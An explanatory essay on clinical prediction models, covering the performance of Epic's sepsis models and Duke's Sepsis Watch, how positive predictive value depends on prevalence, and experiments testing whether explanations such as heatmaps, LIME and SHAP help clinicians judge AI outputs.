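*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a combination of many decision trees, trained on each hospital's own records. It predicts organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, which is how doctors now usually define sepsis for research.

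*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
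|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, did worse than the new one at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate blood test (often used when doctors suspect sepsis), its AUC fell by only about 0.02.

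Epic thus replaced a readable formula with a model that is much harder to read, and the alerts improved. This is evidence against a general preference for readable models, but it is not very strong, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time. A new regression with the same corrections might have done nearly as well.

The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has completed a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the scores became reliable, so the researchers left them out of the test. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alerts helped patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than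 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What an alert means in a particular hospital

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

Even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a sepsis alert is less likely to be correct in a hospital where fewer patients have sepsis. Suppose two hospitals use the original alert, with the sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% that the Michigan team measured. In the first hospital, 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The alert catches 23 of them and also goes off for 158 of the other 930, so about 13% of its alerts are correct. In the second hospital, 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The alert catches about 7 of them and goes off for 167 of the other 980, so about 4% of its alerts are correct.

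Calculating an alert's positive predictive value from a hospital's own sepsis rate and a published study's sensitivity and specificity can give a badly wrong answer. In the 2026 results, Michigan's figures for the new version combined with MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8% give a positive predictive value of 6%. The measured value at MetroHealth was 20%, because a much smaller share of patients without sepsis set off the alert there than at Michigan.

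Wong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. More of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is probably easier to predict, and Michigan's patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. The first version similarly performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

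The same score also means different things at different hospitals. At the thresholds in the table, a patient with a score of 20 would set off the alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Each hospital also trains the new version on its own records, so the models are not quite the same.

Functional understanding can go out of date as well. A nurse at Michigan who had learned what a score of 6, the old alert threshold, meant in practice would have had to start again when the new version arrived. Alerts can also change the records that researchers use to check them. They may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which the research definition of sepsis counts as signs of suspected infection. A model could therefore appear more accurate because staff had begun to act on its alerts. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so this effect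 was probably not large at their four sites.

### Using a neural network without explanations

Duke's previous sepsis alert was a pop-up that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team of doctors, nurses and data scientists replaced it with Sepsis Watch, which the emergency department began using in November 2018.

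The developers trained the model on 42,000 hospital stays at Duke. One part of the model estimates how each vital sign and laboratory value changes between measurements. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for data that arrive over time, combines these estimates with patient details such as age and medical history. Every hour, the network estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours.

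The team did not set out to explain these estimates. Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis and often about whether a particular patient has it, and researchers do not fully understand how it develops, so it was unclear what a good explanation would contain. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability to improve it. They reasoned, correctly, that the treatment is much the same whatever caused the sepsis. But a doctor first has to decide whether the patient has sepsis, and an explanation of the estimate could help with that.

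At Duke, rapid response nurses, who deal with emergencies throughout the hospital, monitored all the patients in the emergency department on a tablet. A red card marked a patient at high risk of sepsis, and a black card marked one who already met the criteria for it. For either colour, the nurse telephoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat. If the doctor agreed that the patient had sepsis, the nurse then checked that the patient received each step of the recommended treatment on time. The designers had not planned for nurses to read a patient's chart before calling, but the nurses soon started doing so in order to describe the case and answer questions.

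The nurses' work mattered because most of the red cards were false alarms. The card turned red when the estimated risk passed 60%, but only 20% of patients above that threshold had sepsis. Anyone who took the estimated risk literally would have been badly misled, much as Dr Hall would have been by the 28.9% on the pneumonia score. This positive predictive value is not much better than the 12% at Michigan, and the difference may only reflect sepsis being more common among Duke's patients. The larger difference was that a false alarm was less disruptive at Duke, because a nurse looked into it before interrupting a doctor. This is close to the arrangement that Epic said a low threshold would suit.

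### Testing, limits and a label

The developers tested the model on emergency visits from a later period than its training data and found an AUC of 0.94. It ran silently for three months before the launch, when only four clinicians, who had helped design it, had access. Doctors reviewed patients' charts to choose the threshold. After the launch, a committee of hospital leaders met every month to discuss problems and individual cases, and an outside board oversaw safety. A screen in the developers' office displayed the model's current scores.

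They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" label, using drug labels as a guide. It tells clinicians, among other things:

- The model picks out patients for further assessment, and clinicians should not use it to diagnose sepsis or choose treatment.
- Nobody has tested it in intensive care, so staff should not use it there without further evaluation.
- Developers trained it to detect the first episode of sepsis during a stay, and its accuracy for later episodes needs more study.
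- It gives no reasons for a high score, so clinicians have to weigh the score against other information about the patient.
- Another hospital should test it on local patients before using it.
- Staff should stop using it if they become concerned about how people are using it, or if its performance deteriorates.

Nearly all of this is functional understanding, and it resembles London's proposal to restrict each model to the uses that trials support. A hospital can write such a label for a model it built itself, but for a commercial product it relies on what the vendor discloses, which depends partly on the law.

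The label omitted some information that clinicians wanted. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses at Duke, starting four months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the system. Both groups felt they knew too little to judge whether the model was valid. The nurses generally thought it was accurate, but the doctors were more doubtful, and several asked for feedback on cases that the model had caught and they had missed.

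One doctor had noticed that a blood culture order seemed to count heavily, because a call from Sepsis Watch would follow about an hour after each one. Another had noticed false alarms in patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call. These doctors were learning to predict the model's outputs and errors by working with it, but their impressions came from a few memorable cases, and nobody had checked them against the records.

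The remark about blood cultures also suggests that Sepsis Watch shared a weakness with Epic's first version. Sepsis Watch's developers deliberately included clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, because this made the model more accurate. Some of that accuracy may have come from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

### Whether patients benefited

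The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says the hospital has doubled the share of sepsis patients who receive the recommended treatment within three hours. The registry entry on MedPath lists a completed study of 32,003 patients in a single group, so the study had no comparison group without the system. Its main outcome was whether patients received the recommended treatment.

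It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the neural network. Duke's clinicians had thought from the start that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up after someone recognised the disease. A nurse with a checklist and a telephone might have fixed much of that with a simpler model or no model. Completing the recommended treatment is also a surrogate outcome, as suppressing extra heartbeats was in CAST, although there are better reasons to expect treatment completion to save lives.

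There is some evidence on whether a different deep-learning model reduces deaths. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares two emergency departments before and after they began using it. Deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported passing the warning on to a doctor, which they did in about 55% of cases. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that care was improving for other reasons, so a randomised trial would be more convincing.

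### What clinicians ask to know

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The researchers asked them to imagine an unexpected warning from a model, such as an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had seemed safe. The clinicians wanted to know which patient features had led to the warning, how certain the model was and where it was likely to fall short. They would accept an imperfect model if they knew why it underperformed. All ten said their continued use of a model would depend on whether its predictions proved right for their own patients.

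In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians who already used a system that warns when a patient may be deteriorating. The clinicians trusted the system more when they thought it was accurate and when they could see what had contributed to a warning. They also tended to trust it more when it agreed with their own impression of the patient.

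Agreement with clinicians is a poor test of a sepsis alert, because a warning about a patient the nurse is already worried about adds little. The most valuable warning is a correct one that nobody expected. Some agreement is also built into this system, because it calculates risk from what nurses write in their notes and how often they record vital signs. Clinicians who judge the system by how often it agrees with them may come to trust it because it reflects what they already think.

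*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2026) describes clinicians who found a better way to use a disagreement with a model. Over 18 months, the researchers followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. They spent 73 hours observing clinicians at a Norwegian hospital, where three specialists tried the system on nine infants. One specialist asked to see what the model had seen, to find out whether the two of them were "thinking alike". The developers had expected the specialists to ask how the network worked.

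The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video, so that the specialists could replay the parts with high scores. For one infant, the system estimated a 76% risk, although the specialists thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The specialists still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

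The graph shows when the predicted risk was high but not why. In another video, the specialists saw a clenched fist while the score was high and assumed this was what the model had detected, but it may not have been. The study was about trust, and with nine infants it could not show whether the graph made the specialists' judgements more accurate.

The 30 clinicians in these three studies mostly asked for functional understanding. They wanted to know when a model fails, how certain its output is and how that output compares with their own assessment. Several also wanted to know which features mattered for a particular patient, but only controlled experiments can show whether that information improves their decisions. Interviews can reveal why clinicians might ignore a system, but they are less useful for finding out what makes it safe, because people rarely ask about dangers they do not know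 exist. A list of important features would not have shown the clinicians in Toronto that only one alert in eight was correct.

### What pilots do when they lose track

Airline pilots face a similar problem with automation, and their training includes a rule for it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) explains that pilots must always understand what the automated system is doing. If they lose track, they reduce automation step by step, or switch it off entirely, and fly manually until they understand the situation again. In 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines flight to San Francisco relied on an automatic system to control their speed without realising that they had set it up incorrectly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed.

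The rule requires pilots to know what the software is controlling, what it will do next and when it is safe to use, but not how it works. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds its limit. Ong and colleagues want clinicians to have a similar "operational understanding" of AI. This would include the main factors behind a risk score but not the inner workings of a neural network, and they warn that too much detail can lead to misplaced trust.

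Taking over manually is safe only for people who can still do the job. Pilots practise in simulators, for at least 48 hours every three years in the European Union, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand when conditions are easy. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians should also regularly work without AI and rehearse what to do when it fails. They cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to look for growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using AI.

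Hospitals may find it hard to follow the pilots' rule. Wong and colleagues wanted to compare both versions of the Epic model without any alerts reaching staff, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. Nurses also have a harder time noticing a failure than pilots, who can check their airspeed on an instrument. A nurse gets no signal when an alert fails to go off, and a patient with missed sepsis may look like any other patient who got worse. Researchers at Michigan found the 1,709 missed cases only by going back through the records.

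## Experiments that gave clinicians explanations of AI outputs

When clinicians ask what led to a warning, developers usually respond with a post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of the findings that raised a risk score. These explanations give partial information about how a model works. Researchers can test whether they also improve clinicians' functional understanding by showing some clinicians a model's output with an explanation and others the output alone.

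The most useful experiments report separately how often clinicians follow correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. Average accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians anticipate the model's errors. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive will lead them to follow it more often, which raises their accuracy if the model is usually right. If the explanation helps them anticipate errors, they should also reject more wrong outputs.

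### How the explanations are calculated

For a simple saliency map, a program calculates how much the network's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score from 0.700 to 0.702, the score's sensitivity to that pixel is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. The program gets this figure for every pixel by working backwards through the network once, then colours the pixels with the largest values. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does a similar calculation for one of the network's last layers. Each position in that layer corresponds to a patch of the image, so Grad-CAM's maps look like soft blobs of colour.

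A saliency map shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not how. If the coloured area includes both a cloudy patch of lung and the edge of the heart, a doctor cannot tell which raised the score. Hatherley and colleagues, in their defence of post-hoc explanations, quote Rudin's complaint that these maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

LIME makes small changes to the findings in a patient's record, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The altered records most like the real one have the most influence on the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation. For an image, LIME hides patches of the picture instead.

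SHAP is easier to follow with numbers. Take an invented model that predicts the risk of death from two findings:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither finding | 4% |
| Fever only | 8% |
| Low blood oxygen only | 12% |
| Both findings | 40% |

Suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common, so that the average prediction is 16%. For a patient with both findings, SHAP has to divide the 24 points between 16% and 40% among fever and low oxygen. It adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results:

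- With fever first, the average prediction for patients with fever is 24%, so fever adds 8 points. Low oxygen then adds the remaining 16.
- With low oxygen first, the average prediction for patients with low oxygen is 26%, so low oxygen adds 10 points. Fever then adds the remaining 14.

Fever gets (8 + 14) / 2 = 11 points and low oxygen gets (16 + 10) / 2 = 13. Ten findings have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample or use faster formulas for particular kinds of model.

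A doctor who reads that fever contributed 11 points might expect the risk to be 29% without it. The model would return 12%, because it predicts a far higher risk when both findings are present than when only one is. The SHAP values are correct by their own definition, but they would mislead anyone who used them to predict how the output changes. Making such predictions correctly is one of the three tests of functional understanding.

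### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a faulty model. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine vignettes about real patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

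The first two vignettes had no AI output, and clinicians got 73% of these diagnoses right. The next six came with a model's rating for each disease, and the ninth with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. Some ratings came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.

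The Hospitalist reports how accuracy changed from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With a biased model and no heatmap, clinicians were right only about 62% of the time. They lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases patients did not have.

The heatmaps showed the fault. Michigan Engineering describes one that highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. The team had trained the model behind it to predict age but presented it as a diagnostic tool. Bone density falls with age and has no bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

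Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Their benefit with the standard model was similar, at 1.5 points. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect the fault, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased models.

To draw a useful conclusion from highlighted bones, a clinician has to realise that bones reveal age, that the model may therefore be rating age instead of disease, and that its ratings will be too high for old patients. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Jabbour similarly says in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating.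 A plain warning that the model gives high pneumonia ratings to nearly everyone over 80 would have given clinicians the conclusion without the heatmap, but the experiment did not include such a warning.

The clinicians were younger than average, and an online survey leaves out much of what happens on a ward. Six cases also gave them little chance to learn how the model behaved, whereas doctors at Duke who had begun to notice patterns in Sepsis Watch's false alarms had been using it for months.

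### Heatmaps that made radiologists more accurate

A year later, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reported a much better result. In this study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Every radiologist saw the same AI score for each image, from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the score.

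Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of images with lesions that a radiologist identified and the share of images without lesions that the radiologist cleared. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Radiologists took about ten seconds per image in both groups.

The groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 normal images without heatmaps and in about 10 with them, which means fewer unnecessary CT scans for patients.

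Heatmaps increased the share of correct AI outputs that radiologists followed from 72.4% to 82.1%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without them. The percentages for wrong outputs rest on just five images, because the AI missed two of the seven lesions and, judging by its balanced accuracy, wrongly flagged three normal images. The paper reports no significance test for the difference, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

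Each radiologist in the heatmap group saw 45 correct outputs and five wrong ones, and followed about 4.4 more of the correct outputs and overruled about 0.3 fewer of the wrong ones. If those rates held in other hospitals, heatmaps would reduce the number of correct readings only where the AI was wrong on more than about half of the images. This is a good argument for showing heatmaps if all mistakes are equally serious. But a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, and a hospital may particularly need its radiologists to catch the AI's errors if a new scanner has made those errors more common.

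Senoner and colleagues ran the same experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Here heatmaps did help with the AI's errors, since workers overruled 96.9% of its wrong outputs with them and 86.4% without.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

More recent experiments have mostly had results similar to those with the radiologists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. With explanations, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved the combined score, but the paper warns against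 concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a medical question and cites its sources. The citations offer evidence for the answer rather than an account of how the model works. In principle, a doctor should find that evidence easier to judge than a heatmap.

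Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The results look less reassuring once they are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA:

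| Situation | Response | A source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, sources that seemed to support CORA's answer were a reasonable sign that it was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and its sources seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

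Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers had convincing citations, so the citations may not have caused the difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more easily convinced by its citations. Also, no group saw the answers without citations, so the 11.8-point gain could have come from the answers alone.

Studies of saliency maps give little reason to expect them to help clinicians much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

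Some studies that found a benefit from explanations did not test whether people could reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a benefit, but its participants saw only cases in which the AI was correct. In such a study, participants would score perfectly if the explanations persuaded them to always agree with the AI.

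Two studies found some signs that explanations may help people when the AI is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, participants who saw explanations lost more confidence after a wrong AI prediction than participants who saw the prediction alone, and gained more after a correct one. This would be expected if explanations helped people recognise errors, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people reading radiology reports sometimes corrected their own wrong answers after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, apparently because the explanation made them reconsider the report.

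### Predicting what a model will do

All of these experiments measured clinicians' decisions. Researchers can measure functional understanding directly by asking people to predict the model's behavior. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes the two usual tasks. In forward simulation, a person estimates what the AI will output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one feature of the case to get a different output. These tasks match the tests of predicting an output and predicting a change.

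Hatherley and colleagues rely on an experiment of this sort when they write that explanations can help users predict how outputs will change. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, recruited 782 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend and 561 to predict which kind of tree was most common in an area of forest. Participants made 32 predictions, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's, and then giving a final one. Some saw no explanation. Others saw one of four kinds:

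- which features mattered most to the model in general
- how much each feature had contributed to this prediction
- similar cases from the training data
- the changes that would have reversed the prediction

*Are Explanations Helpful?*, by Wang and Yin, tested explanations of a model on two tasks, one about reoffending and one about forests. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about reoffending. Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it was uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree. After the tasks, participants answered factual questions about the model. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three aims, according to the paper's abstract. On the reoffending task, showing how much each feature had contributed to the model's output met more of the aims than the other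 explanations did.

Other experiments have found only scattered benefits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the outputs of a model that used tabular data, which is encouraging for hospital risk scores. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations were better at simulating the model than people who saw other information about its predictions.

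Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They created both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly which part of each case determined its classification. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines with a highlighted section and predicted whether the AI would call each line "Class A" or "Class B". Participants could not rely on medical knowledge or skill at reading images. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they predicted 20 more without it.

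The researchers gave one group highlighting that exactly matched the part that mattered, and gave the other groups highlighting that overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the AI less well with 70% or 55% overlap than with perfect highlighting. The comparison between 85% overlap and perfect highlighting was inconclusive.

Even when the heatmap's highlighting was completely faithful to the model, only some participants predicted the AI's outputs much better than chance. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, which fits the view that people can have functional understanding without knowing a system's internal steps. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was completely faithful, so a clinician who feels that a heatmap has helped them understand an AI may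 be mistaken.

These participants were not clinicians, and people who can predict a model's answers do not necessarily make better decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that results from simplified tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer, did not predict results when people used the AI to make actual decisions. One likely reason is that people who know how a model behaves may not stop to apply that knowledge when it gives them an answer.

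### Why the results differ

Experiments with similar heatmaps have had very different results, and much of the difference seems to depend on what people could check themselves. When a heatmap highlights one corner of a circuit board, a factory worker can compare that corner with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can look again at a highlighted spot in the lung, and neither needs to understand the AI to do this. In Jabbour's experiment, looking harder at the bones would not have helped, because the fault was in the model.

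If this is right, the heatmaps in Senoner's experiment may have helped by showing radiologists where to look, without improving their functional understanding of the AI. A circle drawn by a colleague might have helped just as much. But when the AI misses a lesion, the heatmap may not highlight it.

The kind of error also matters. Senoner's AI made ordinary mistakes on a few images, while Jabbour's biased models made systematic ones. Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's participants gained less from explanations of the standard model because seeing the biased models had made them distrust the AI generally. That could account for part of the gap between 1.5 and 4.7 points, although the experiments also used different tasks and measures of accuracy.

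Findings on expertise seem to conflict. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of specialists who score sleep recordings, cites an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. Wang and Yin got better results with explanations on the task that people knew more about. Both could be true if people need enough knowledge to check an explanation but gain less from it once they can do the task well alone. Checking explanations in the factory task took little knowledge, and when Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with members of the public, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the workers.

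The form of the explanation also matters. The sleep study describes an experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better when the AI pointed to features of the patient's own image than when it showed them typical examples for comparison. The systematic review of imaging studies describes a trial with 118 non-experts in which altered images, showing what would have changed the AI's answer, led to better understanding and more trust than LIME did. But more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and Wang and Yin found that explanations of this kind did not help people trust the AI to the right degree.

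Finally, explanations are more likely to raise accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the people using it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) noted that earlier studies had found gains only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, people would do best to accept every output, so any explanation that increases agreement will help. Senoner's radiologists were in a similar position. Their balanced accuracy without heatmaps was 79.1%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. With heatmaps they did slightly better than the AI, so they were not just copying it, but most of their gain came from agreeing with it more often.

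### "Ersatz" understanding and its defenders

Critics doubt that post-hoc explanations provide any understanding. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold" that gives users only "ersatz" understanding. They argue that a second model that imitates a black box produces a rationalisation, and that clinicians who find it plausible may stop questioning the output. Hatherley and colleagues reply to this argument, but first mention experiments that seem to support it. Saliency methods produced reassuring maps even for untrained networks. In another study, explanations that offered no insight into a recommendation led to about as much trust as real ones.

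Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that an explanation of how a model reached an output does not show that the output is correct, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept a prediction for a particular patient. They prefer to rely on thorough testing of the model. Their objection would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation. A doctor might know for certain that a network diagnosed pneumonia because of a cloudy area in the lung, but the cloudiness could still be a tumour.

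In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher offers a reply to Babic that resembles Páez's defence of explanations that are "true enough". The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they had no size and did not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure of ordinary air very well, because those details hardly matter at normal pressures. Fleisher thinks methods such as LIME can work the same way, by leaving out features that make little difference to an output.

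Idealisation is useful only if it leaves out the right things. In the SHAP example, replacing four predictions with two numbers left out the extra danger of having both findings together. Mistakes in an explanation matter too. In Baer's experiment, people predicted the AI's output less well once the highlighting was only 70% accurate, and a clinician can't tell from a heatmap whether it is 95% or 60% accurate.

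Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can improve functional understanding, make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions, even if the explanations don't replicate the model's reasoning. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they point out that human explanations are imperfect too. To help clinicians justify decisions, they suggest supplementing explanations with information about who designed a system, how reliable it is, what data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. This is sensible, but most of that information would give a clinician functional understanding without any post-hoc explanation.

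Their evidence for the other two benefits is weaker than it looks. They cite Senoner's experiment to show that saliency maps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and quote the statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. In Senoner's paper, that statement follows a result about the factory workers. The radiologists overruled wrong predictions slightly less often with the maps. The experiment supports the claim that explanations can make clinicians more accurate, but it did not measure functional understanding.

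Wang and Yin measured how well people understood a model. But their participants were not making medical decisions, and the benefits of explanations depended on the kind of explanation and how much people knew about the task. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that doctors who can predict how a change in the data will affect an output can better decide how much weight to give that output. This is plausible, but neither study tested whether explanations give doctors this ability.

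Babic's view is also too sweeping, because explanations can provide real understanding. LIME improved people's ability to predict a model that used tables of data, and some of Baer's participants learned to anticipate an AI from highlighting alone. In medicine, though, the evidence so far supports using explanations to direct attention to something a clinician can verify much more than it supports using them to decide whether a model is trustworthy.

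### Measures against over-reliance

Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which post-hoc explanations sometimes worsened automation bias (over-reliance on a system's output) and another in which they reduced it. They recommend combining explanations with cognitive forcing, which means interrupting users at the moment of decision so that they think the case through. A system might hide its output until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, make users wait 30 seconds, or present several possible answers instead of a single recommendation.

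Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind in *To trust or to think* (2021) and found that the measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preferences could easily reject the design that best reduces over-reliance.

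Deciding first gives clinicians a judgement of their own to compare with the AI's, but they can still give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. All of the physicians in Chanda's study committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases. They might have done so more often if they had seen CORA's answer from the start, but the study had no group that saw it first.

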